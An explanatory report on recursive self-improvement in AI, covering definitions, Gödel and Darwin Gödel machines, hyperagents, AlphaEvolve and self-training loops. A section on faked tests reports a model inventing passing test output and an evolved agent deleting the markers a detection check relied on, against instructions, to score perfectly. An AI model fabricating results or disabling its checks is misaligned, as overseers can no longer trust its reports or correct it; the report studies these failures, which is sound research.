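# Recursive self-improvement of AI systems and why its course is hard to predict

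## What recursive self-improvement means and why it is called uncharted

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which an AI system helps to build a better AI system, which then helps to build the next one. The idea dates from the 1960s, but for decades it had little to do with anything engineers could do. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) attributes its new practical relevance to recent models' ability to program, do mathematics and research, use tools, and keep a long piece of work coherent.

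In a televised discussion, a researcher from Johns Hopkins University called recursive self-improvement (RSI) uncharted. Many people inside the AI companies talk about it the same way. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?*, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, is pursuing RSI as a goal but does not know how to "safely get all the way to aligned, full RSI" (an "aligned" system aims at what its developers intend). How far the word "uncharted" is right depends on what one takes RSI to be.

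### How a model is built

The systems in question are mostly large language models, such as OpenAI's GPT series and Anthropic's Claude models. A very large set of numbers, called weights, determines how such a model turns input into output. A training program sets the weights, rather than a person, and much of the work at an AI company goes into preparing, running and checking that training.

Building an AI model begins with data. Staff collect text, computer code and images, remove duplicates and rubbish, and look for material on subjects the collection lacks. Existing models can do much of the filtering and write new examples. They are less help when somebody has to get the data from its owner. Hindustan Times' *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?* gives the example of negotiating for a collection of scientific papers that nobody has digitised.

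Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, repeats one exercise an enormous number of times. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns probabilities to what might come next. The training program then adjusts the model's weights slightly to make the true continuation more probable. This can occupy thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. An AI can write the pretraining code, make it faster, and diagnose failed runs. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a routine upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude little more than access to the computers, and in about two hours Claude traced the crashes to one obscure debugging flag. Anthropic estimates that this would normally have taken two or three days of work.

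Pretraining produces a model that continues text. Post-training turns it into one that answers questions, writes working programs and declines some requests. Much of the recent gain in code and mathematics came from one post-training method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) explains that the model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and training makes text like its successful attempts more likely. Nobody has to read the attempts, so this stage lends itself to automation. Its reliance on checkable answers also limits it, because a lot of what researchers do, such as deciding that a question is not worth asking, has no answer of that kind.

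A trained model only produces output. To act, it needs a scaffold, an ordinary program that gives it tools, memory and instructions. A model in a scaffold that takes many steps on its own towards a goal is an agent. Since the scaffold is plain code, an AI can rewrite it in minutes without a training run. The next stage is testing for ability and safety. Models can write test questions and grade answers, though someone still has to decide whether to trust the grader. All of these stages use compute, the processing power that the company owns or rents. An AI can find ways to use compute more efficiently, but it cannot produce more chips by writing code.

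Anthropic sorts AI development into engineering and research, and says people and Claude have similar roles in both as of 2026. In engineering, people set the goal and Claude can find the method. In research, Claude can match or outperform skilled people at running a well-specified experiment. A large gap remains in choosing goals, judging which results to believe, and deciding when to give up on an approach.

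### One turn of the loop

Suppose an agent at an AI company reads a model's failed attempts at long mathematical problems and proposes that post-training reward useful intermediate steps as well as right answers. The agent writes the code, trains two small models that differ only in this respect, and compares them. If the change helps, the agent tries variations; otherwise it revises the plan and tries again. The newsletter Turing Post describes this cycle as the basic research loop, but so far the agent has improved only a small test model that nobody will use.

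The change now has to work at full scale, and it may not. When Anthropic had a group of agents work on a problem in AI safety research, they did far better than two human researchers had, but the result did not transfer cleanly to the large models the company sells. Changes that do work at scale go into the next big training run, along with many others from people and other agents. The company eventually tests the resulting successor, fits it into a scaffold and gives it to its own staff. The process is recursive if the successor is better than the original agent at proposing and testing changes, because the next round then starts with a better research agent. A successor that solves harder mathematics problems but is no better at research does not give the next round this advantage.

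*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models this mathematically using two quantities, recursive gain and delay. The recursive gain is the amount by which a more capable AI raises the productivity of later AI development, though some of the potential gain may be lost during evaluation, training and deployment. The delay is the time it takes for an improvement in capability to speed up research. AI progress would follow a very different course with a large gain and a delay of a year than with a modest gain and a delay of a week.

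### What counts

Companies disagree about what counts as recursive self-improvement. According to the Los Angeles Times, some use the term whenever AI contributes to improving models, while others reserve it for AI that does the work fully autonomously.

Under a loose definition, recursive self-improvement has been under way for years. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, says developers have long used one generation of models to write code for the systems that create the next. In 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, took a middle position. He granted that AI helping humans do research faster was not the same as an AI rewriting its own code autonomously, but still called it a "larval version" of recursive self-improvement (Fortune, 2025). Anthropic uses a strict definition, an AI system "capable of fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor",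 and says it does not yet have one. Its co-founder Jack Clark also used a strict definition in October 2025, when he denied that the company had self-improving AI and claimed only "AI that improves bits of the next AI, with increasing autonomy", as Béchard reports in Scientific American.

So a headline that recursive self-improvement has begun may be true or false depending on which definition the speaker uses. Elon Musk said in March 2026 that each model at xAI builds the next one, but that the process was not yet fully automated. By his account, recursive self-improvement had begun at xAI under the loose definition but not under the strict one.

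Researchers tend to focus instead on whether an improvement feeds back into whatever does the improving. *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (2026) defines recursive self-improvement as a system taking part in modifying itself, keeping the modification, and using the revised version both for its ordinary work and for further improvement. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) reduces this to whether a retained change alters how the next improvement comes about. Turing Post applies a demanding version of the test, which it says most current agents fail. Under this test, an agent that tries one fix after another within a fixed plan is merely repeating itself with feedback. Recursion begins when the agent uses what it has learned to rethink the plan, for example the training method or the way of evaluating results.

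Autonomy and feedback can occur separately. An agent that works alone overnight to improve a delivery firm's routes is fully autonomous, but the process is not recursive because better routes do not improve the agent. A laboratory where people approve every experiment may still have strong recursion if each model makes the following experiments quicker; *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* explicitly allows for a tight loop with substantial human participation. The share of code that AI writes, a figure Anthropic publishes, therefore cannot establish whether recursive self-improvement is under way. As *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out, more AI participation does not by itself demonstrate a sustained process of improvement, and a claim of autonomy means little unless it specifies how much people still do and at which points.

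In this report, "recursive self-improvement" means the repeated process, however much of the work people still do. "Full automation of AI research" means the stage at which AI carries out every step of building its successor without human work.

On 10 September 2026, Duan and colleagues posted a paper about the road to "the last AI built by humans" that divides recursive self-improvement into five levels, from AI that executes improvements (Level 1) to AI that improves the process of improvement itself (Level 5). People lead most of the development at the lower levels, and the AI takes over more of it as the level rises, according to Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?*. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026), a paper about skills for robots, places its own system on the first three levels, although that system improves material outside the model and leaves the model's weights unchanged.

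An older scale, which Roman Yampolskiy proposed in 2015, has only three steps but defines them more sharply. As *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) describes them, the first is self-modification, in which a program alters its own code without necessarily getting better at anything, as some computer viruses do. The second, weak recursive self-improvement, raises performance within a fixed method, and its returns inevitably diminish. The standard example is automated search for better neural network designs. The third, strong recursive self-improvement, improves the ability to improve, which creates a feedback loop with no obvious end. According to that paper, no deployed system had convincingly achieved this as of July 2026.

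A ladder of levels conflates what the AI improves with how far people have stepped back. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) puts these on separate axes. The first axis is what improves: behaviour in use, skills learned in training, the evaluator that defines "better", or the research process itself. The second is whether a person takes part in the loop, only reviews a machine-generated signal, or is absent. This grid is less memorable than five levels but fits the evidence better, because a system can be far along one axis and at the start of the other.

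### Whose self?

All these definitions use the word "self", and Salvaggio asks what exactly it refers to. The question matters because when one model helps build the next, the new one usually starts from fresh weights. It benefits from code, data and experimental results that its predecessor produced, and perhaps from text its predecessor wrote, but it is a different model. The old model is unchanged and can keep running alongside the new one.

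In Harvard Gazette's *Who knew self-improvement could be so terrifying?*, Jonathan Zittrain, a professor of law and computer science at Harvard, describes an AI creating a better child, which creates a child of its own. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains in a footnote that "self" means only that the process refers back to itself, and that "recursive auto-improvement" would do equally well. On this definition, the improver can be a system of agents, people, automated tests and computers, as well as a single program that rewrites itself.

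A claim of recursive self-improvement means different things depending on what the "self" includes. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026), a review of the evidence behind such claims, sorts studies on this basis, by whether the thing that changed includes the system running the loop or is a separate target. If the self is one agent and its scaffold, researchers can keep a copy of the old version and compare it with the new one. If the self is an entire company, it includes the staff and the chip supply, and every well-run firm improves itself in that sense.

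Salvaggio's deeper worry is about the signal used to judge which changes are improvements. Agents with the same training vary little, and a closed system that feeds on its own output may end up like a microphone in front of its own loudspeaker. The analogy is weakest where an outside check exists. A program that crashes has failed, however the model that wrote it rates it, and Salvaggio accepts that code is among the tasks a machine can verify. The worry is stronger for the parts of research that have no such check. Zittrain adds that people might also ask each new AI to refine the definition of "better". After a few generations, the resulting models could be quite unlike the first, having been improved according to a standard its makers never chose.

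### From Good to Yudkowsky

I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing, set out the original argument in 1965, and it did not require a machine to improve itself. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow and leave human intelligence far behind. In his best-known phrase, he called the first such machine "the last invention that man need ever make". He added a condition in the same sentence, which Scribner (2026) quotes in full in *What "RSI" means and why some fear it*, that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

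Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of advanced AI since the early 2000s, popularised the term "recursive self-improvement". In his account, the process starts with a "seed AI" that is good enough at improving itself to get the process going, but does not have to surpass everyone at everything, as Good's machine did. This starting point is closer to what the companies now have in mind.

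Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine supports his conclusion that it could design a better machine, but it doesn't establish that an intelligence explosion would follow. For that, each improvement must be large and quick enough, and the difficulty of finding further improvements must not grow faster than the machines' ability. An ultraintelligent machine might design a successor that is one per cent better, and the successor might then need twice as long to find the next one per cent. This would still be recursive self-improvement, but progress would gradually stall. The outcome depends on these quantities, which nobody can determine by reasoning alone.

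### What "uncharted" claims

Recursive self-improvement is called uncharted partly because it would reach a stage without precedent, since no earlier technology took over the work of inventing its own replacement. Recursive improvement in a broader sense does have precedents. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, by a writer who works at OpenAI, calls the use of AI to improve AI a long-standing practice in the field, and *From AGI to ASI* finds parallels in human evolution, from changes in the genetic code to the division of labour. Anthropic says it has no good intuitions about a world with full automation, because the present economy runs on people and on tools that people built. Conitzer argues that even clear frameworks for thinking about the likely outcomes are missing, and offers a quick game-theoretic analysis of a narrower decision, whether to start the process when a rival faces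 the same choice.

A separate claim is that nobody has measured the quantities that matter. These include the recursive gain, the delay, and what *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* calls frontier hardness, which is the rate at which direct improvement gets harder as capability advances. Most existing numbers are proxies. For example, Anthropic warns that its count of lines of code almost certainly overstates the true gain in productivity.

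Even small systems are hard to measure well. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* checks whether the headline score comes from the same tasks that decided which changes to keep, since a system will look good on the test that shaped it. It checks whether a rival without the recursive step had the same budget, because taking the best of many tries can also raise a score. It also checks for controls, such as a loop that receives shuffled feedback or accepts changes at random, and how often the researchers reran the entire loop instead of retesting one finished system. An AI company probably couldn't meet this standard for a whole generation of models. It will rarely train its largest model twice just to compare, and there is no otherwise identical company that did the same work without AI.

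The remaining complaint is that a few companies hold the most direct evidence on how much AI speeds up AI development, and outsiders see only what those companies release. In November 2026 METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, published an estimate of how far AI had accelerated progress at Anthropic. Anthropic had commissioned the study and given METR's staff extensive access, but it redacted what METR regarded as its most useful evidence. According to Salvaggio, Anthropic's stated reason was that the material might help other companies. Some sceptics at rival companies, speaking for themselves, found the public version lacking in rigour, and Hyperdimensional attributes this in good part to the redactions. Anthropic's shares were due to start trading two weeks after the study appeared, which is another reason for outsiders to want the raw evidence.

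Insiders have better data about the present, but that doesn't mean they are hiding a complete forecast. They say they don't know what happens later either, and Anthropic lists what happens to alignment under full automation among the things it is least certain about.

Companies could end the secrecy by publishing, and better experiments could supply some of the missing numbers, but only recursive self-improvement itself, or something close to it, can supply a precedent. The claims also need not hold equally for every part of the process. The parts to examine are code that rewrites itself, models that train their successors, automated research, the growth that may follow, the limits that hardware and people impose, and the inheritance of goals and safeguards. For each, we need to know whether anything like it has happened before, whether anyone has measured it, and whether people outside the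 companies can see the measurements.

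## Systems that rewrite their own code

Self-rewriting code is the easiest part of recursive self-improvement to study outside an AI company, because a university group can afford to experiment on a scaffold. In all the systems described here, an AI changes programs while the underlying model's weights stay fixed.

### The Gödel machine

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes the strictest version of the idea, a program that may rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the rewrite helps. It is named after the logician Kurt Gödel, who in 1931 constructed mathematical formulas that refer to themselves.

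A Gödel machine starts with two pieces of code. One deals with the outside world, for example by steering a robot, and need not be good at it. The other searches for proofs. The machine also stores axioms that describe its hardware, its own initial program, whatever its designers know about the environment, and what counts as success. Success is typically the total reward the machine can expect over the rest of its life:

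u(s, Env) = E[ r(t) + r(t+1) + … + r(T) | s, Env ]

Here s is the state of the machine, Env is the state of its environment, r(t) is the reward at the present moment t, and T is the end of the machine's life. E is the expected value.

The proof searcher generates programs that would rewrite the machine, each paired with an attempted proof. It continues until it proves that running one of these programs now gives a higher u than leaving the code alone. The machine then runs that program, which may replace anything, including the proof searcher. "Leaving the code alone" includes continuing the search and perhaps finding a better rewrite later, so the proof also shows that rewriting now is better than waiting. Schmidhuber concludes that every rewrite the machine carries out is the best available, given its axioms and resources.

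The guarantee limits which changes a Gödel machine can make. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic contains true statements that it cannot prove, so the machine has to pass over some changes that would help. Schmidhuber does not see this as a serious problem, since people could not prove the benefit of those changes either. But engineers adopt unproved changes every day, and most of them work. Proofs also take time to find. Going through all proofs in order of length takes time that grows exponentially with the length of the proof. Schmidhuber's searcher does better by testing short programs that generate proofs, but a real machine still cannot use an improvement if it cannot finish the proof.

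For an agent built on a language model, it is hard even to write down the axioms a proof would need. For example, whether a new tool for running tests helps the agent depends on how the model reacts to it, and a tool tuned for one setting may confuse the agent in another. Nobody knows how to derive that reaction from the model's weights, so the practical course is to add the tool and see whether it helps. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), the source of this example, describes a system that tests changes to its own code instead of proving that they help.

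### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine begins with one simple coding agent, which used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the main experiment. The agent had a command line and a file editor that could only display or overwrite a whole file. The system keeps an archive of agents, which at first contains only this one, and then repeats four steps.

First it picks a parent from the archive at random, with odds that favour agents that score well and have few working children. The weight of each agent is

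w = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n)

where α is the share of test tasks the agent solves and n is its number of working children. An agent that solves half the tasks and already has four children gets a weight of 0.1. A newcomer that solves only a fifth of them gets about 0.05, so the system will still try it fairly often.

Next, a separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's code and the record of a task the parent failed. It suggests one general improvement, written as a request to a programmer. The parent carries out the request on a copy of its own code, and the modified copy is the child.

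The system then tests the child on ten coding tasks, mainly to check that it can still edit code. If it can, it gets 50 more, and on the harder benchmark the most promising agents go on to 200. The system stores the child if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scored worse than its parent.

Zhang and colleagues had coding agents rewrite their own code over 80 rounds. On SWE-bench, a collection of real problems from open-source Python projects, the best agent's score rose from 20% to 50%, about level with the best publicly available agent whose score the benchmark's staff had checked. On Polyglot, which has exercises in several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. One 80-round run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost roughly $22,000.

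The improvements would look familiar to programmers. The file editor gained the ability to show selected lines and to replace one passage instead of the whole file. Later agents made several attempts at a task and had a model choose the best. The winning agent's ancestors from rounds 4 and 56 scored below their own parents, so a system that kept only improvements would have discarded them.

The researchers removed parts of the system one at a time to find out which mattered. The Polyglot scores here are for a sample of 50 tasks, so the full system's score is higher than its score on the whole benchmark.

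| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot sample |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20% | 14% |
| Full system | 50% | 38% |
| Always picks the top scorer as parent | 39.7% | 30% |
| Starting agent makes every change | 39% | 28% |
| No archive, only the latest agent | 23% | 14% |

Comparing the full system with a version in which the starting agent makes every change shows how much recursion contributed. That version still searches for better agents, but never uses them to make further changes. It achieved 19 of the full system's 30-point gain on SWE-bench and 14 of its 24-point gain on Polyglot, so more than half of the improvement came from ordinary search and the rest from recursion. The archive mattered more than recursion, since the system hardly improved without it.

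The remaining gap may also overstate the effect of recursion, because the reduced versions cost only about $10,000 per run on SWE-bench. The comparison therefore doesn't meet the equal-budget test that careful reviewers apply to such claims. But the version with a fixed improver made its gains early and then levelled off, so more money might not have helped it much. More direct evidence also suggests that the later agents were better at modifying agents. In the full system, 51.3% of the child agents could still edit code, compared with 32.5% when the starting agent made every change.

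### Faked tests and a gamed detector

When its input became very long, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote out a tool call and an invented result as plain text instead of calling the tool. In one record, it wrote test output showing that all six tests had passed and explained what each had verified, although no test had run.

Zhang and colleagues had the Darwin Gödel Machine try to stop a model from imitating tool calls instead of making them. Their scaffold added markers to the record whenever a tool ran, so the same markers in the model's own text meant it was imitating a call. Agents earned up to two points on each of three tasks, first for showing no sign of imitation and then for actually using tools.

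Over 150 rounds, one agent scored 1.67 out of 2.0 by legitimate means. Its ancestors had improved the logging of tool calls and tried ways to strip invented results from the text. Another agent got a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications by removing the code that wrote the markers the detector looked for, despite instructions to leave them alone. The detector then had nothing to find, and the model could go on inventing test results.

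This is reward hacking, scoring well on a measure without doing what the measure was meant to capture. The researchers had hidden the detector's code from the agents, and they saw more reward hacking when they left the code visible. The agent may not have meant to deceive anyone. Comments in the altered code describe the change as a switch to a more structured format, so it may have been a clumsy attempt to tidy the code. The loop rewards such a change whatever the intent, because it selects on the score. The archive preserves every version, so a person reading the changes could see what had happened in this case, but that gets harder as the changes become larger and more numerous.

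### Improving the improver

The Darwin Gödel Machine rewrites its agents, but it cannot edit the instructions for diagnosing failures, which people wrote. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* reports the criticism that such designs are rigid where they most need to be flexible. The fixed procedure does little harm in coding, where an agent that gets better at the test also gets better at editing itself. If the test were writing poetry, an agent that got better at it would not necessarily get better at editing itself.

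*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) removed this restriction. A hyperagent is a single program with two parts, a task agent that does the work and a meta agent that can rewrite any of the program, including its own code. The meta agent starts with only an instruction to modify any part of the code.

In coding, the extra freedom brought no visible benefit. Hyperagents went from 8.4% to 26.7% on the full Polyglot benchmark, which the researchers call comparable to the older system's result. The benefit appeared in two other tasks, predicting whether a conference had accepted a research paper and writing the reward function for training a simulated four-legged robot. The robot task used walking for practice and raising the body as high as possible for the final test. Over five runs, the median score on unseen tasks rose from 0 to 0.71 for papers and from 0.06 to 0.37 for robots.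 With the meta agent frozen in its initial state, the scores reached only 0 and 0.21.

The starting score of 0 on papers came from answers in the wrong format, so part of the gain came from learning the right format. When the researchers adapted the older system's instructions to each task by hand, that system scored 0.59 and 0.35. The hyperagents' lead over it was not statistically significant, but they clearly made the manual adaptation unnecessary.

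A further experiment measured skill at improving separately from skill at the task. The researchers froze meta agents that had evolved on papers and robots, then gave each 50 rounds to produce a program that grades solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. None had worked on mathematics before. Their median gain was 0.63, while the untrained meta agent gained nothing. Moving only the meta agent to the new subject kept nearly all of the benefit (0.62), and moving only the task agent kept little (0.10). This is good evidence that the meta agents had become better at improving, and that this skill carried over to a new subject.

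The evolved code suggests why. The hyperagents had written a tracker that compared recent scores with older ones, and a memory that stored their conclusions between rounds. One entry noted that the 55th generation rejected too many papers, that the 64th was better balanced, and that a later correction had gone too far.

But the head start did not last. After 200 rounds of evolution, the experienced hyperagents reached 0.64 and those starting from scratch reached 0.61, a difference that could easily be chance. Experience made the search faster but did not clearly raise the final score. Zhang and colleagues say the hyperagent results do not yet establish self-accelerating improvement.

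Other successors change narrower parts of the procedure. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by how productive an agent's descendants are as a group, and Live-SWE-agent, which rewrites its tools during a task. In *Mendel Gödel Machine*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) observe that earlier systems base each change on a single failure. Their system can also compare an agent's attempts at several tasks, or show the agent how one from another branch of the archive handled the same task. They report consistent gains on SWE-bench and Polyglot.

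### AlphaEvolve

The systems described so far improve an agent. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve applies a similar search to programs of any kind, including some that Google uses to train its models. A user supplies a working program, which can be very crude, and marks the parts that may change. The user also writes an evaluation function that runs any version of the program and scores it (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, *AlphaEvolve*, 2025).

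AlphaEvolve takes a parent program from its database, along with some other good programs as inspiration, and puts them into a prompt with their scores. A language model replies with specific edits. AlphaEvolve applies the edits, runs the evaluation function on the result, and stores the new program with its score. The 2025 version used two models. Gemini 2.0 Flash produced many ideas quickly, and the stronger Gemini 2.0 Pro occasionally contributed better ones. AlphaEvolve runs easy tests before hard ones, so bad programs use little computing time. A promising one may use around 100 hours.

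The evaluation function lets the search run for thousands of attempts without supervision, because the language model's proposals are often wrong and wrong ones get low scores. Building on earlier successes also helps. Results were clearly worse when Novikov and colleagues gave the model the same initial program each time. The full system found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, where the previous best general method, from 1969, needed 49.

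The result most relevant to recursive self-improvement concerns a kernel, a small routine that Google's chips run repeatedly while training Gemini. This kernel multiplies large matrices by cutting them into blocks, and AlphaEvolve searched for a better rule for choosing the block size. The mathematics stayed the same, so a bad rule could slow the kernel but not make its results wrong. AlphaEvolve used half of the matrix shapes collected from real use to guide its search, and the other half were used to test the rule. The new rule made the kernel 23% faster on average and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. Novikov and colleagues say that days of automated experiments replaced several months of engineering, though Google DeepMind's own announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), describes the earlier effort as taking weeks.

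AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini, so Gemini helped to speed up its own training, but the loop is weak. A training run of 100 days now ends one day sooner, which makes the next model slightly cheaper to train but not a better programmer. Judging from the two percentages, the kernel took up only around a twentieth of training time, so even an infinitely fast version would have saved about 5%. In the terms of the previous section, the recursive gain was small and the delay long. Novikov and colleagues call the gains "moderate" and say that feedback into the next version of AlphaEvolve takes months.

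A year later the tool was in wider use. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) describes the tool as a regular part of designing the company's next AI chips, and says it took two days to find better rules for managing cached data, a job that had taken people months. The payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its large models. The companies selected and reported these successes themselves, and the 2026 account gives no new figure for Gemini's training time. The method doesn't depend on Google's secrets. The open-source system in *CodeEvolve* (2025) matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks.

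### Where the method stops

All these systems are limited by a model they cannot change. In the Darwin Gödel Machine's experiments, 80 rounds of evolution with OpenAI's o3-mini raised the agent's score on Polyglot from 14.2% to 30.7%. Replacing o3-mini with the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the original scaffold produced a larger gain, from 14.2% to 35.6%, and the evolved scaffold then added only about one point.

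SWE-bench gave the opposite result. The original scaffold scored 19% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, no better than with the older model, while the evolved one scored 59.5%. This is probably because SWE-bench tasks often require changes to several files in a large project, which are hard to make with an editor that overwrites whole files. A better scaffold can therefore help a model use more of the ability it already has, sometimes much more. How much it helps depends on the model and the task. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that newer models do well on coding benchmarks with simpler scaffolds, but they expect some parts of scaffolds, such as external memory and parallel work, to remain useful on harder tasks.

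The need for an automatic score is a tighter restriction. AlphaEvolve is little help when testing an idea requires a laboratory experiment that nobody has automated. Even in mathematics, writing the score can be most of the work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) found that experts using AlphaEvolve spent many months discovering hidden constraints and working out which scoring would lead to valid solutions. Hyperagents handled paper review, which requires judgement, but only because the reviews could be scored against past decisions by human reviewers.

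Two 2026 systems try to loosen this restriction. In *SelfSearch* (2026), an agent rewrites itself using records of its earlier rewrites, without task scores. The idea is that reading unfamiliar code, finding faults and checking repairs are useful practice for other work. The Red Queen Gödel Machine, described in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, keeps the scores but lets the evaluators evolve along with the agents, so that the test stays informative as the agents improve. The episode with the deleted markers makes the danger clear, because a system that can rewrite its own evaluator has one more way to get a high score without deserving it. The hyperagent researchers kept the evaluator out of reach partly for this reason.

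It is unclear whether the gains level off. In the Darwin Gödel Machine experiments, they flattened early when the improver was fixed, but the researchers leave open whether the full system would improve further beyond 80 rounds. The hyperagents' small advantage after 200 rounds might mean that recursion had stopped helping, or only that the score was getting harder to raise, since going from 0.7 to 0.8 usually takes more work than going from 0 to 0.1. A score with a maximum is poorly suited to detecting acceleration. Giving the search more freedom may not help either. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the more open-ended the process becomes, the harder it is to keep it from degenerating.

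The most direct way to improve an agent's underlying model, instead of keeping it fixed, is to let the agent rewrite the program that trains the model. Zhang and colleagues considered this for the Darwin Gödel Machine but left it out because training a new model for every new version of the agent would have taken far too much compute.

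## Models that train themselves or their successors

Some researchers try to improve a model's weights by having the model write its own exercises and learn from them. Others have an agent train a different model. Nearly all of this work concerns post-training, which a university can afford if the model is small enough.

### One round of self-training

Suppose a small language model is being trained to read code. When a program prompts it for an exercise, the model writes a function that sorts a list of words by length and returns the last one, with "fig, plum, pear" as the input. A computer runs the function twice to check that it works and gives the same result both times. The result is "pear", because plum and pear are equally long and the sort keeps them in their original order. That result becomes the exercise's correct answer, so a person doesn't have to write one.

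Next, the model receives the function and the input without the result, and makes eight attempts at predicting it. Three attempts arrive at "pear" and five at "plum". Each right attempt scores 1 and each wrong one 0. A common form of reinforcement learning, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares each score with the average of the group:

advantage = score − average score of the group

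The average here is 3/8, or 0.375, so a right attempt has an advantage of +0.625 and a wrong one −0.375. Many versions also divide this advantage by the spread of the scores. The training program then adjusts the weights to make text like the right attempts more likely and text like the wrong ones less likely.

If all eight attempts had been right, or all eight wrong, every advantage would have been zero and the model would have learned nothing. Useful exercises are therefore ones the model solves some of the time, and several systems reward the exercise writer for producing them. The updated model then writes the next batch.

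*Absolute Zero* (2025) describes a loop of this kind that needs no human-written tasks. A single model both writes the tasks and solves them. Some tasks ask for a program's output, some for an input that would produce a given output, and some for a program that fits a set of examples. The system runs every proposed program before using it, to check that it is valid, safe and consistent.

R-Zero, another self-play system from 2025, treats the solver's most frequent answer as correct instead of having a computer determine the answer, according to *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026). In the exercise above, this method would have taught the model to answer "plum".

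A model can also write study material instead of exercises. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025) describes SEAL, a system in which a model reads a passage and writes a "self-edit", which is new training text about the passage, sometimes with settings for the training run. A fixed program trains the model on that text, and the model then answers questions about the passage without seeing it. An outer round of reinforcement learning rewards the self-edits that led to better answers, which makes the model more likely to write similar ones.

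After this training, the model's own notes raised its score on the questions from 33.5% to 47.0%, more than notes by OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did. But the questions came from SQuAD, a collection written by people, so SEAL judged its notes against a human-made answer key. The program that applies the notes also stays the same. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026), a follow-up that uses a model with eight billion weights, points out that a self-edit could in principle be any code, including code that changes the scaffold. Both projects restrict self-edits to training data and settings because the full range of possible edits is too large to search.

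### Why the gains stop

Self-training would be a small working example of recursive self-improvement if each round made the next more productive, but so far the gains usually stop after a few rounds. *R-Diverse* (2026) reports that R-Zero typically levels off or gets worse after three rounds, drifting back towards the ability of the model it started from. The paper's own system, which tries to keep the exercises varied, was still improving after five rounds. The third round is therefore not a natural limit, though five rounds is still a small number.

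*SQL-Zero* (2026) used self-play to train models with three and seven billion weights to turn questions into database queries. The first round helped, but repeating the process brought no further gain. The models' entropy, a measure of how widely they spread probability over possible next words, fell from 0.34 to about 0.06 by the third round. A choice between two words has an entropy of 0.34 if the odds are 89 to 11, and 0.06 if they are 99 to 1 (using natural logarithms). A model that is nearly certain of every word makes eight almost identical attempts, so the advantages in the formula above are mostly zero. This might explain the plateau, but the experiment used single runs and could not separate the effect of falling entropy from that of less varied exercises or too little training.

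The exercise writer can also go wrong. *Self-Play Only Evolves* traces the collapse of several systems to a writer that drifts towards trivial or unsolvable tasks. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) cites a study that attributes the plateau of long runs to a writer that hacks its reward. For example, a writer that is rewarded most when half the solver's attempts succeed could collect that reward by asking for the result of a coin toss, which teaches the solver nothing.

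Another explanation, which would be harder to fix, is that self-training mostly "sharpens" a model, so that it reliably gives answers it used to give only some of the time. In the exercise above, the model already reached "pear" in three attempts out of eight. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* also cites a 2024 finding that models got better at answering on the first try, but their answers became less varied and they did worse on unfamiliar kinds of problem. If sharpening is the main effect, the starting model has a limited stock of such answers, and each round uses up some of it. Some methods also have a ceiling by design. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* notes that SPIN, which trains a model to tell its own earlier answers from human ones, provably ends up imitating the human data.

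### An agent trains a 30-billion-weight model

An agent training another model has more to work with than a model practising alone, because it can bring in outside data and change the training method. *A-Evolve-Training* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public example with a human comparison. Over several weeks, the Amazon team had agents post-train a 30-billion-weight Nvidia Nemotron model. The goal was a high score in a public contest of logic puzzles, where the solver has to work out a hidden rule, such as one for changing a string of bits.

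People first built and checked a complete training setup, which scored 0.80, and then did not intervene until the final entry. Each round started eight agents. One reran the original setup to measure how much scores varied by chance, and the other seven each explored a different kind of change, such as the mix of training data or the learning schedule. The agents wrote the code, launched training runs, repaired failures and reported their results. Another agent used the reports to rewrite the search plan for the next round. Every new agent started from the original setup, not an earlier winner, so only the plan carried over. The team had first tried giving agents specialised jobs, as in a human research group, but this did not work.

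| Round | Internal test | Contest score |
|---|---|---|
| Human-built setup | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.86 |

The agents' model scored 0.86 and ranked eighth of about 4,000, while the best human entry scored 0.87. The 0.86 may slightly overstate the model's ability because every round used the public contest score as feedback, though human entrants had the same feedback.

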